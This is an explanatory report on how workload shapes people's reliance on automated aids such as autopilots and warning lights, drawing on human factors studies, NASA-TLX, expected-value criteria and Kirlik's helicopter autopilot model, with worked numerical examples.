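# How workload changes the decision to rely on automation

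## What is meant by relying on automation, and by workload?

Relying on automation means leaving a task to a machine, or acting on the machine's output, when a person could do the task by hand. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have asked for decades why people rely on automation too much in some settings and too little in others. Workload, roughly how much of a person's mental capacity their tasks take up, is an obvious possible explanation, because someone with too much to do has good reason to hand some of it over. But handing over a task and then monitoring the machine both take effort.

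*Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) describes a laboratory simulation where this trade-off is easy to see. One person flies a scout helicopter over partly forested country, looking for cargo and enemy craft, and also commands four friendly helicopters by typing instructions at a terminal. The scout coasts to a stop while the person types, because nobody is flying it. The person can instead turn on an autopilot by marking a destination on a map and pressing a button. The autopilot steers the scout around the trees, but at a lower top speed than a human pilot can reach.

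When a command needs typing, the person can keep flying by hand and type when they can, switch the autopilot on and look up now and then to see where the scout is going, or switch it on and not look again until the typing is done. Looking up catches errors but slows the typing. If they don't look up, they can give the typing their full attention, but any error goes uncorrected in the meantime. The engagement cost is the time and effort of setting the autopilot up and switching it on and off. The supervision cost is the time and effort of watching it, checking its output and correcting it. A doctor whose software marks suspicious spots on a scan has much the same options, except that the software may not need to be switched on.

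### Reliance, compliance and misuse

This report uses "reliance" broadly, to include both a pilot handing over the flying and a doctor accepting the software's marks. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, calls the same behaviour "dependence". Reliance comes in degrees. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treat it as engaging or disengaging an aid, but they admit that this is a simplification, since an aid can have many modes and people can use only some of them.

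Narrower terms are useful for aids that raise alerts. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system, using the example of a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot shows compliance by acting because the light comes on, and reliance, in the narrow sense, by doing nothing because it stays dark.

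The two need separate names because the same aid can deserve a lot of one and little of the other. In an invented example, ice is present on 50 of 1,000 occasions, and the light catches 90% of these cases and comes on falsely in 10% of the rest. That makes 45 correct alarms, 5 misses, 95 false alarms and 855 correct silences. The light is right on 900 occasions, so its reliability is 90%. Only 45 of its 140 alarms are genuine, a positive predictive value of about 32%, while 855 of its 860 silences are correct, a negative predictive value of more than 99%. A single reliability figure does not show this gap, which depends heavily on how rare the hazard is.

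In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and narrow reliance on how often the absence of an alarm is correct. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* with 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3. A red cue before the grid meant that the 3 was probably there, and a green cue meant that it probably was not. For some groups, the researchers kept the red cues at 90% correct and set the green cues at 75% or 95%. For the others, they kept the green cues at 90% and set the red cues at 75% or 95%. They measured how much each cue shifted a student's threshold for reporting a 3, compared with blocks that had no cues.

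Students' compliance with the red cues did not differ detectably with the quality of the green ones, but their use of the green cues did differ with the quality of the red ones. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students made no detectable use of the green cues, even though those were right 90% of the time. So false alarms can also keep people from benefiting when an aid correctly gives no alarm. The groups were small and the experimenters did not vary workload, but the asymmetry is enough reason not to assume that every kind of reliance rises when compliance does.

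In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two ways that reliance on automation goes wrong, which they called misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (neglect or under-use). They also used "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without regard for the people who must work with it. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Patton, however, uses "misuse" for both over-reliance and under-use.

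Calling someone's reliance on automation "misuse" is a judgment that requires a standard for how much they should have relied on it. That standard plausibly depends on what else the person had to do at the time, and it can't be derived from a count of how often busy people follow an aid.

### Trust is an attitude

People, including researchers, often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an aid will help a person reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, which also depends on their intentions and on circumstances such as workload. A helicopter pilot may trust the autopilot fully but fly by hand because there is no time to set a destination, or distrust it but switch it on because they have urgent typing to do.

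People's stated trust in automation is, on average, only weakly correlated with their reliance on it. Patton collected published correlations between the two and found a mean of .15 (.13 in her discussion), which corresponds to about 2% of the variance. Individual studies ranged from −.23 to .71, so trust may matter a good deal in some settings. Even so, a trust questionnaire can't replace a measure of behaviour. If busy people report more trust in an aid, that doesn't show that they use it more.

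### Task load and workload

Task load is the number, pace and difficulty of the tasks a situation presents. Workload is how much those tasks strain a particular person. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define it as the burden on the operator of reaching a given level of performance, and stress that it is not a fixed property of the task. Patton defines it as the mental resources a task requires divided by the resources the person has available. Under either definition, ten commands an hour may be a light workload for a practised operator and an overwhelming one for a beginner.

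The distinction matters for reliance because people act on the load they feel. Hart and Staveland point out that operators who think their workload is excessive may behave as if overloaded, for instance by dropping tasks or settling for a lower standard, even when the demands are objectively low.

It also matters which task becomes harder. In the helicopter simulation, denser forest would make flying harder, and flying is the task that the autopilot can do. More commands to type would add to a concurrent task that competes for the pilot's attention, while the flying stayed the same. Dense forest may be too hard for the autopilot as well as the pilot, in which case handing over control helps little. Extra typing leaves the autopilot as good as before but takes away the time the pilot would need to fly by hand or to check what the autopilot is doing. If an experimenter reports only that "difficulty"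 went up, readers can't tell which task became harder.

### How researchers measure workload, and why the measures disagree

The simplest way to measure workload is to count the items to track or the messages per minute. These counts describe task load but don't measure how hard a given person finds it.

Performance is a closer measure of a person's workload, but only over part of the range of demand. As long as someone has capacity to spare, they can meet a rise in demand by trying harder, and their scores stay at the ceiling. Once demand exceeds their capacity, a point often called the "red line", scores fall. Patton therefore regards performance as a valid measure of workload above the red line and a poor one below it. Below the line, an operator with plenty of spare capacity can score the same as one with almost none.

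Rating scales are meant to fill that gap. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, on which people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the original version, each person also goes through every pair of these six dimensions and picks the one that better fits their own idea of workload (Hart, 2006, *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*). A dimension's weight is the number of times it is picked, and since there are fifteen pairs, the weights add up to fifteen.

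The weighting can change the result a lot. Suppose someone gives these ratings out of 100: mental demand 80, physical demand 10, time pressure 90, effort 70, frustration 30 and performance 40 (higher meaning worse). The plain average is 53. If the same person's choices give time pressure a weight of 5, mental demand 4, effort 3, performance 2, frustration 1 and physical demand 0, the weighted score is 73. Many researchers skip the weights to save time. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions. Some favoured the plain average, some favoured the weighted score and some favoured neither.

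Workload ratings and performance don't always change together, which matters when people do several tasks at once. In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, Wickens and Yeh (1988) theorize that performance depends on how much mental effort a person invests, how efficiently that effort works, and how far the tasks compete for the same mental resources. Felt workload rises with the effort invested and with the demand on working memory. An operator offered a bonus may therefore try harder, raising both the performance score and the workload rating. But an earlier report by Yeh and Wickens found that ratings were less sensitive than performance to how strongly two tasks competed. Two tasks that both need the eyes could therefore severely impair performance on each other without feeling correspondingly harder.

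Hart notes that watching a display for rare events looks undemanding but can still produce very high workload ratings, apparently because it is boring. She also doubts that anyone is close to setting a threshold for excessive workload on the NASA-TLX that would hold across tasks, since people rate each task partly against whatever they did just before. Some researchers add physiological measures such as heart activity, but these have discrepancies of their own. *Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, found no single reliable and valid framework for measuring workload.

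When people rely on an aid no more under "high load" than under "low load", the experiment may not have raised the load in any sense they could feel. Patton dropped a study from her review because its manipulation had changed neither performance nor workload ratings. Correlations between workload ratings and reliance are also hard to interpret. Someone who hands the flying to an autopilot may report a lower workload as a result, so light workload would appear to go with heavy reliance.

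### Aids that are always on and aids that people switch on

An always-present aid, such as the carburettor light, runs throughout, and the person decides only whether to follow it. A discretionary aid, such as the autopilot, does nothing until someone engages it. Most research has looked at always-present aids, as Patton points out, and few studies have tested whether the findings hold for discretionary ones. Workload seems to affect reliance on the two kinds differently. In several studies, people relied more on always-present aids as their tasks became harder, though Patton also cites a couple of studies that point the opposite way. Experiments before Patton's mostly found that task difficulty made no difference to the use of discretionary aids. Some of these were very small (one had ten participants), and Patton's own experiments gave mixed results.

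One plausible reason for the difference is the effort needed to engage the automation. A busy person can accept an alert already on the screen with almost no effort, but engaging an autopilot takes several seconds of attention when they have the least to spare.

The claim that load raises reliance is therefore several claims, and evidence for one may not support another. Load may raise reliance on an aid that is already running but not on one that has to be switched on. It may even raise compliance without raising narrow reliance. In a study by Chien and colleagues that Patton reviews, people complied with an aid more under high task load, but their narrow reliance was greatest under low load.

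People often add a stronger claim, that load raises reliance whatever the aid's reliability. This could mean two different things, as some made-up figures show. Suppose that people with little to do follow an aid that is right 60% of the time on 50% of occasions, and an aid that is right 90% of the time on 80% of occasions. If, under heavy load, they follow the poorer aid on 60% of occasions and the better one on 90%, they rely more on both but still distinguish between them as sharply as before. If they instead follow the poorer aid on 80% of occasions and the better one on 85%, they again rely more on both, but they have nearly stopped taking reliability into account. The second outcome would be far more worrying, because most of the extra reliance has gone to the aid that is wrong four times in ten. An experiment has to vary both load and reliability to tell these outcomes apart.

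## When does an aid beat doing the task by hand?

Leaving aside the effort of using it, an aid is worth relying on when its mistakes would do less harm than the person's own. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) turned this idea into a criterion for failure detection, which means noticing that a system such as an engine or a reactor has gone wrong. The criterion uses expected value, multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The job should go to the person or the machine, whichever has the lower expected loss.

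### The expected-value criterion

The calculation requires the probability that a failure is present, the error rates of the person and the machine, and the losses from a miss and a false alarm. Sheridan and Parasuraman also include the benefits of correct decisions. A simple way to do this is to measure the loss from a miss as the difference in outcome between missing a failure and catching it, and the loss from a false alarm as the difference between raising one and correctly doing nothing.

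Let $p$ be the probability of a failure, $C_m$ the cost of a miss and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The aid misses a share $m_a$ of real failures and raises a false alarm in a share $f_a$ of normal cases. Its expected cost per case is then

$$p\,m_a C_m + (1-p)\,f_a C_f$$

The person's expected cost has the same form, with their own error rates $m_h$ and $f_h$. The aid is the better choice when its total is the smaller one, which rearranges to

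$$p\,C_m\,(m_h - m_a) > (1-p)\,C_f\,(f_a - f_h)$$

An aid beats doing the task by hand when the benefit of missing fewer failures outweighs the harm of raising more false alarms. If the aid misses fewer failures and also raises fewer false alarms, it is better regardless of how serious each kind of error is or how rare failures are. Those factors matter only when either the aid or the person misses fewer failures but the other raises fewer false alarms.

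Workload has no term of its own here. Sheridan and Parasuraman treat the failure probability and the costs as the same whoever does the job, so workload has to enter through $m_h$ and $f_h$, because a busy person makes more mistakes. (A false alarm may also cost more when it interrupts someone busy, but that raises $C_f$ for both parties.)

### An invented example

The carburettor light from the previous section misses 10% of real ice and comes on in 10% of ice-free cases. Ice is present 5% of the time. Suppose missing ice carries a penalty of 100 units and treating an ice-free engine carries a penalty of 5. The pilot can also check for ice without the light, by watching the engine instruments. With little else to do, the pilot misses 8% of real ice and raises false alarms in 4% of ice-free cases. With heavy radio traffic to handle, those rates rise to 35% and 8%. All the figures are made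 up, including those for a poorer light that the table adds for comparison.

| Who looks for ice | Misses | False alarms | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.975 |
| Unhurried pilot | 8% | 4% | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Overloaded pilot | 35% | 8% | 1.75 | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| Poor light | 30% | 15% | 1.50 | 0.71 | 2.21 |

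For the good light, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.50 from misses and 0.95 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.475 from false alarms, for a total of 0.975. The unhurried pilot does better than the light on both kinds of error and should ignore it. The overloaded pilot should rely on it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. If the pilot's two error rates rise in step, the pilot's expected loss reaches 0.975 a quarter of the way from unhurried to overloaded, at about 15% misses and 5% false alarms, and beyond that point the pilot should rely on the light.

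Even an overloaded pilot does better than the poor light. So by this criterion, a higher workload makes it reasonable to rely on some aids that weren't worth relying on before, but not on every aid.

That last comparison is close, though, and depends on the other inputs. If ice were present on 10% of occasions, the cost per occasion would be about 3.68 with the poor light and 3.86 with the overloaded pilot, because misses would weigh more and the light misses ice slightly less often. If ice were present on fewer than about 1 occasion in 250, even the good light would do worse than the overloaded pilot, because nearly every occasion would be ice-free and the pilot raises slightly fewer false alarms.

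The extra load comes from the radio, so the light's error rates stay the same. If the ice had become harder to detect, the light might have become worse too, like the autopilot in denser forest. Both sets of error rates would then need to be measured again.

In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) judge whether reliance is a mistake by its expected gains and losses. They hold that a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. By that standard, relying on the good light would be misuse for the unhurried pilot, and ignoring it would be disuse for the overloaded one.

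Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that people who are better than a machine at a task may not stay better when they are tired or short of time. The designer therefore has to decide "who does what and when", rather than follow the traditional strategy of permanently giving each function to whichever is better at it. Airline pilots already change the allocation during a flight. They usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation themselves during takeoff, and often hand both over to automation during the cruise.

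### Setting an alarm for a pair

Under this criterion, the pilot must choose between the warning light and the instruments. But most people who have an alarm also check for themselves, which changes what makes an alarm good.

An alarm typically compares some measurement with a threshold. The measurement tends to be higher when there is a failure, but the values for failures and normal cases overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Moving it doesn't change the detector's sensitivity, which signal detection theory defines as the number of standard deviations between the average measurement for failures and the average for normal cases.

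Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule for a detector working alone. It should signal a failure when the measurement is more than $\beta$ times as likely under a failure as under normal conditions, where

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_f}{C_m}$$

The best threshold for a carburettor light that works alone is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95. The good light has equal miss and false-alarm rates, which puts its threshold at 1 if the measurements follow two bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed. Its setting is therefore almost perfect for a light that works alone.

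Designers usually choose the threshold that gives an alarm its own best rates of detection and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that this threshold need not be the best one when the alarm works with a person. They modelled an operator and an alarm that monitor the same process through noisy, partly overlapping information. When the alarm goes off, the operator may look at the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and then act. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the alarm's threshold combined with the operator's way of monitoring. Sorkin and Woods argued that designers could do much better by choosing the threshold with the operator's workload in mind.

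A simpler invented case shows why. A control-room alarm performs like the good light, with 45 correct alarms, 5 misses and 95 false alarms per 1,000 cases. Making its threshold stricter would give about 40 correct alarms, 10 misses and 40 false alarms. With the same penalties for errors as before, the first setting is better for the alarm alone, with a total penalty of 975 units per 1,000 cases compared with 1,200.

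The comparison changes if an operator investigates alarms before acting, assuming an investigation always reveals the truth. An operator with time to investigate every alarm misses 5 failures under the first setting and 10 under the stricter one, so the first setting is still better. A busy operator can investigate only 80 alarms per 1,000 cases and can't tell in advance which are genuine. Under the first setting, this operator investigates 80 of the 140 alarms, catching about 26 failures and missing 24. Under the stricter setting, the operator can investigate all 80 alarms and misses only 10 failures. The better threshold therefore depends on how busy the operator is, even though the alarm's sensitivity is the same at both settings.

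A stricter alarm, which gives fewer false alarms but misses more, is not always better for busy people. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, read Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person with an alarm can outperform the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare, but their own results favoured more false alarms. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while an alert helped them spot aircraft on a collision course. In both experiments, the basic on-off version of the alert correctly classified 60 of 80 aircraft. It made ten misses and ten false alarms in the first experiment, and four misses and sixteen false alarms in the second. Pilots complied less with the alert that gave more false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the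 flying task.

A likely explanation is that an alert with few misses lets pilots keep their eyes on the flying while it is silent. But 46 of the 80 aircraft were on a collision course, so even the alert with more false alarms was right 42 times out of 58. The control-room alarm, at its looser setting, was right 45 times out of 140. Busy people can probably tolerate extra false alarms when most alarms are genuine, but much less when failures are rare. The comparison is also between two experiments rather than within one, so it is weaker evidence than the size of the effect might suggest.

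### When combining judgements makes things worse

In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, the ideal way to combine one's own judgement with an aid's is to adjust one's own threshold according to what the aid indicates. For the good carburettor light, the pilot's threshold of 0.95 should fall to about 0.11 when the light is on and rise to about 8.6 when it is dark. If the light is on, the pilot should therefore treat the engine unless the instrument readings are more than nine times as likely without ice as with it. If the light is dark, the pilot should treat the engine only if the readings are nearly nine times as likely with ice as without.

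Even a person who combines their own judgment with the aid's perfectly often gains little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person and an on-off aid, each with a sensitivity of 1, can reach a combined sensitivity of about 1.3. If the aid's sensitivity is 2, the combined sensitivity is only 2.06, hardly better than the aid alone. These are upper limits because they assume that the person and the aid make errors independently, and in practice both often work from similar information.

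When workload cuts a person's sensitivity from equal to the aid's to half of it, the most that the person can add to the aid falls from about 30% to about 3%. Someone who gives too much or too little weight to their own judgment can easily lose more than that 3%, and so do worse than the aid alone.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), a paper from the late 1980s that went online in 2013, describes a case where a user and an aid together do worse than either alone. The aid is right 70% of the time, and the user working alone is right 60% of the time. The user accepts half of the aid's advice but can't tell good advice from bad. Considering the advice leaves less time to work out an answer, so users who reject it are right only 40% of the time. Together, the user and aid are right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of cases. Even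 if the user were still right 60% of the time after rejecting advice, the two together would be right 65% of the time, less often than the aid alone.

The user needs to be able to tell when the aid is wrong. Lehner and colleagues next suppose that the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. The pair is then right 66% of the time, which is better than the user alone but worse than the aid. By the same formula, the user would have to accept about 78% of right advice and reject about 78% of wrong advice to match the aid. Load makes matching the aid harder. If a rushed user were right only 20% of the time after rejecting advice, instead of 40%, both figures would have to be about 90%.

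Under other assumptions, the pair can outperform either member alone. With an aid that is right only 55% of the time and a user who accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, the pair reaches 68%. The user could also judge, before seeing any advice, whether they can solve the problem themselves. If they are right about this 70% of the time and deciding takes no time, the pair reaches 74.2% with the original 70% aid.

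Lehner and colleagues argue that, without strong reasons, we shouldn't assume people accept good advice more often than bad. The assumption would mean that the weaker problem solver can outdo the stronger one before doing any work on the problem. This argument seems too strong, because a pilot who is worse than the light overall may still know that its sensor fails in heavy rain. Lehner and colleagues accept something close to this, since they cite an earlier experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked led to much better performance. Their argument is more convincing for someone who knows nothing about where the aid goes wrong, or who has no time to think about it.

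People are poor at combining their own judgements with an aid's. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether images made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with or without an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared the results with seven models of how a person might combine the two judgements, ranging from ideal weighting to settling every disagreement with a coin flip. The results were closest to the two least efficient models.

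Settling disagreements between the pilot and the light with a coin flip can never beat following the better of the two, because the expected loss is halfway between theirs. For the overloaded pilot with the good light, the coin flip would give an expected loss of about 1.55 per occasion, compared with 0.975 for following the light. The unhurried pilot would also do worse, with an expected loss of 0.78 instead of 0.59. Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments found that people were similarly inefficient, giving too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones.

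### The price of time and effort

The expected-value criterion includes only the consequences of right and wrong decisions. It leaves out the time and effort of switching an aid on or checking its output, and the effort of doing the task by hand. Lehner and colleagues include lost time, but only as a loss of accuracy on the same task. Meyer and Kuchar say that their analysis leaves out workload. They note that an aid may add to a person's workload, or may supply information with less effort than other sources. In that second case, even an aid with fairly low sensitivity could be worth having.

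Small losses of this kind can reverse the choice. The overloaded pilot did better than the poor light by only about 0.08 units per occasion. If watching the instruments makes the pilot miss radio calls, and missing them loses more than 0.08 units per occasion, the poor light is the better choice. The effort of using an aid can also outweigh its benefit. The good light saves the overloaded pilot about 1.16 units per occasion, but an equally accurate aid that needed setting up and watching might take up pilot time worth more than that.

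## When is an aid not worth switching on?

People may leave a good aid switched off because of the time it takes to switch it on and off. Kirlik (1991), in *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*, the status report that contains the helicopter study, illustrates this with multiplication. A computer multiplies far faster than a person, but nobody would write a program just to multiply 28 by 34, because writing it takes longer than working out the answer. Kirlik built a model that includes the switching time, which the expected-value criterion leaves out, and published the work as a journal article in 1993.

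### An autopilot that nobody used as intended

Ten crews took part in the study, five with one member and five with two, all young men from a university. They flew 30-minute missions and earned points by engaging enemy craft and bringing cargo back to base. The one-person crews had to both fly and type commands to the friendly helicopters, while in the two-person crews one member only flew, so typing never interrupted the flying.

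The experimenters expected these lone pilots to switch the autopilot on before typing and to take back control afterwards. A skilled pilot could do better than the autopilot, which reached only 75% of the top speed available by hand and burned about twice as much fuel. But without the autopilot, the helicopter would coast to a stop while the pilot typed, so even slow automated flight was better during that time.

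None of the five lone pilots used it this way. Two flew almost entirely on autopilot and one almost entirely by hand. The other two used both modes a good deal, but were no more likely to be on autopilot while typing than at other times.

This may be because engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Setup could take anywhere from a third as long as the typing to twice as long. Some commands were also urgent, and delaying one raised the chance of losing a friendly helicopter for the rest of the mission.

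### Four states and two choices

Kirlik modelled the pilot's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent a long series of choices. The modeller lists the states a system can be in and the actions available in each. For every pairing of a state with an action, the modeller specifies how long the state lasts on average, which state comes next and how much reward builds up per second. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns one action to every state, and the best policy has the highest average reward in the long run.

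The helicopter model has four states, because the pilot is either flying by hand or on autopilot, and either has a command to type or doesn't. In each state, the pilot can choose autopilot or manual control.

| State | If the pilot chooses the autopilot | If the pilot chooses manual control |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, nothing to type | Spends $e$ seconds engaging it and earns nothing | Earns $M$ per second until a command is needed |
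| On autopilot, nothing to type | Earns 1 per second until a command is needed | Spends 1 second disengaging and earns nothing |
| By hand, command to type | Spends $e$ seconds engaging it and loses $P$ per second | Types for $E$ seconds and earns nothing |
| On autopilot, command to type | Types for $E$ seconds and earns 1 per second | Spends 1 second disengaging and earns nothing |

The model has six parameters. Three describe the pilot's other work: the average length of a typing session ($E$), the average gap between sessions ($N$) and the penalty for each second that a command waits ($P$). The other three describe the autopilot: the time to engage it ($e$), the time to disengage it (about 1 second) and how well the pilot flies compared with it ($M$). The autopilot earns 1 unit of reward per second, so a pilot with an $M$ of 1.4 earns 40% more by hand. If $P$ is 5, delaying a command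 by one second cancels the reward from five seconds of autopilot flight.

A choice of two actions in each of four states gives 16 possible policies. Kirlik searched them with a method that starts from any policy and calculates its long-run reward. It then changes the action in any state where the other action would do better, and repeats these steps until no change helps.

He kept the typing at 10 seconds, the gap at 40 seconds and disengagement at 1 second. He then varied the engagement time, the pilot's manual performance and the delay penalty to see how the best policy changed. Four policies came out best somewhere in the range:

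- always use the autopilot
- always fly by hand
- switch the autopilot on for each typing session and fly by hand in between
- fly by hand until the first command, then leave the autopilot on for the rest of the mission

The last of these strategies has the same long-run average as always using the autopilot, because the two differ only at the start. It gives better results when the pilot flies better than the autopilot and delaying the first command does little harm.

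If the autopilot flies at least as well as the pilot, the pilot should always use it, however long it takes to engage. If the pilot flies better, the best policy depends on the engagement time and the penalty for delay. With no penalty, switching to the autopilot for each typing session was best over a wide range of engagement times. With a penalty of 5, it was best only when engaging the autopilot took a second or less, and the real autopilot took about 8 seconds.

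### A worked example

In this example, the pilot flies 1.4 times as well as the autopilot, and everything Kirlik held fixed keeps the value he gave it. The long-run reward of each policy follows from what the pilot earns in one cycle of flying and typing.

Always using the autopilot earns 1 unit per second. Always flying by hand earns $M$ during the gap and nothing during the typing, for an average of

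$$\frac{MN}{N+E} = \frac{1.4 \times 40}{40 + 10} = 1.12$$

Switching adds the autopilot's earnings during the typing, subtracts the penalty for delaying the command, and makes each cycle longer by the time spent engaging and disengaging:

$$\frac{MN + E - Pe}{N + E + e + 1} = \frac{66 - Pe}{51 + e}$$

| Engagement time | Switching, no penalty | Switching, penalty of 2 | Switching, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
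| 1 second | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| 2 seconds | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 4 seconds | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 8 seconds | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

These formulas aren't in Kirlik's report, but they follow from the times and rewards in his model, and they match the results he gives. For this pilot, with no penalty, he reports an average of 1.3 when engagement takes one second and 1.1 when it takes more than seven. He describes this as a loss of about 15%, though it is closer to 12% when calculated from the unrounded figures.

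A little algebra shows what makes switching worthwhile. Let $g$ be the average reward from always flying by hand, here 1.12. Switching beats flying by hand when

$$E - Pe > g(e + 1)$$

The left side is what the autopilot earns while the pilot types, minus the penalty for starting late. The right side is the value of the time spent engaging and disengaging, measured by what the pilot would otherwise have earned. With no penalty, switching on the autopilot is worthwhile for this pilot if it takes less than about 7.9 seconds to engage. The limit drops to 2.8 seconds with a penalty of 2 and 1.5 seconds with a penalty of 5.

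The same inequality shows that better pilots should be less willing to switch. They gain no more than anyone else from having the autopilot fly while they type, but they lose more for each second they spend engaging it. With no penalty, a pilot who flies twice as well as the autopilot should switch only if engaging it takes less than about 5.3 seconds.

### Were the crews right?

Kirlik concluded that the three pilots who kept to one mode may have been acting appropriately, given the autopilot they had. His argument relies partly on the task's urgency, which he describes somewhat inconsistently. He says that most typing sessions involved low-priority commands, but later treats high urgency as typical.

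His conclusion mostly holds even if none of the commands were urgent. With an engagement time of 8 seconds and no penalty, switching never beats the better of the two fixed policies by more than about 2%, however well the pilot flies. If a pilot could engage the autopilot in 5 seconds, the largest possible gain would be about 7%. A pilot could easily miss a difference that small over a few missions, or decide it wasn't worth the trouble.

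The model also treats all typing sessions alike. In practice, a pilot might know beforehand that one command will take 15 seconds to type and another only 5. If the autopilot takes 8 seconds to engage and there is no penalty, engaging it is worthwhile for sessions longer than about 10 seconds. But even if half the sessions lasted 5 seconds and half 15, a pilot with an $M$ of 1.4 who switched only for the long ones would gain just 4% over always flying by hand.

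The model explains less well why some pilots preferred the autopilot and another preferred manual control. According to the model, a pilot who isn't going to switch should leave the autopilot on if $M$ is below 1.25 and fly by hand if $M$ is above 1.25. Kirlik doesn't report $M$ for each pilot, so we can't tell whether the two who stayed on autopilot were the weaker fliers.

Based on informal observation, he tentatively suggests that the two who mixed the modes flew by hand when they had to navigate precisely, because the map cursor was sometimes too coarse to mark a spot close enough to cargo or the home base. In the model's terms, manual control had a bigger advantage at those moments, so changing modes made sense even though it had nothing to do with typing.

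This explanation came after the fact and covers five people. It shows that leaving the autopilot off while typing could be sensible, but not that the pilots had weighed the drawbacks in this way.

### What should a busier pilot do?

Kirlik suggested that the autopilot would become more attractive as typing sessions came closer together, but he kept the gap at 40 seconds. The next table varies the gap in his model to show how the best policy depends on the load from the concurrent task, using the same pilot and an engagement time of 8 seconds. Always using the autopilot earns 1 in every row.

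| Gap between sessions | Share of time spent typing | Always by hand | Switching, no penalty | Switching, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 14% | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| 40 seconds | 20% | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
| 30 seconds | 25% | 1.05 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| 25 seconds | 29% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.11 |
| 20 seconds | 33% | 0.93 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.55 |

With a penalty of 5, switching is never the best policy. The pilot should always fly by hand if the gap is longer than 25 seconds and always use the autopilot if it is shorter. With no penalty, switching is best when the gap is between 22.5 and about 38 seconds, but only by a small margin.

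A heavier load can justify relying much more on an autopilot that is no better than before. The change is abrupt for any one pilot. Shortening the gap from 60 seconds to 30 makes the pilot much busier but doesn't change the best policy when commands are urgent. Shortening it from 30 seconds to 20 changes the best policy from never using the autopilot to always using it. Experimenters could therefore find no effect of load or a very large one, depending on which two levels they compared.

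The point at which a pilot should leave the autopilot on also depends on the pilot's skill. With urgent commands, someone who flies 1.2 times as well as the autopilot should leave it on once the gap falls below 50 seconds, while someone who flies twice as well should do so only when it falls below 10 seconds. In a group with mixed skill, average reliance would therefore rise gradually with workload, even if each pilot switched abruptly.

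The quality of the autopilot still matters. Suppose it earned only 0.7 units per second, with the pilot's own performance unchanged at 1.4. With urgent commands, the pilot should then fly by hand until the gap fell to 10 seconds, when typing would take up half the time. If the pilot isn't going to switch back and forth, the general rule is to leave the autopilot on when the share of time spent typing exceeds

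$$1 - \frac{A}{M}$$

where $A$ is what the autopilot earns per second. That threshold is 29% for the better autopilot and 50% for the worse one. At a share of 40%, the pilot should leave the better autopilot on and the worse one off. A high workload makes reliance reasonable for a wider range of aids, as it did under the expected-value criterion, but it never makes reliability irrelevant.

### More load can also mean less reliance

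Shorter gaps are only one way to make the pilot busier, and the others can have different effects.

If commands become more urgent, the best response may be to use the autopilot less. Suppose the autopilot takes 2 seconds to engage and the gap is back at 40 seconds. With no penalty for delay, the pilot with an $M$ of 1.4 should switch it on for every typing session, which earns 1.25 compared with 1.12 for always flying by hand. Once the penalty rises above about 3.3, that pilot should stop using it. A weaker pilot, with an $M$ of 1.2, should also stop switching once the penalty is high enough, but should then leave the autopilot on all the time.

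The length of the interruptions also matters. A pilot who types for 10 seconds after every 20 seconds of flying spends a third of the time typing, and so does a pilot who types for 20 seconds after every 40. If engaging the autopilot takes 8 seconds and the commands aren't urgent, the pilot with short interruptions does best by leaving it on, because switching earns only 0.97. For the pilot with long interruptions, switching earns 1.10 and is the best policy, because each 8-second engagement covers twice as much typing.

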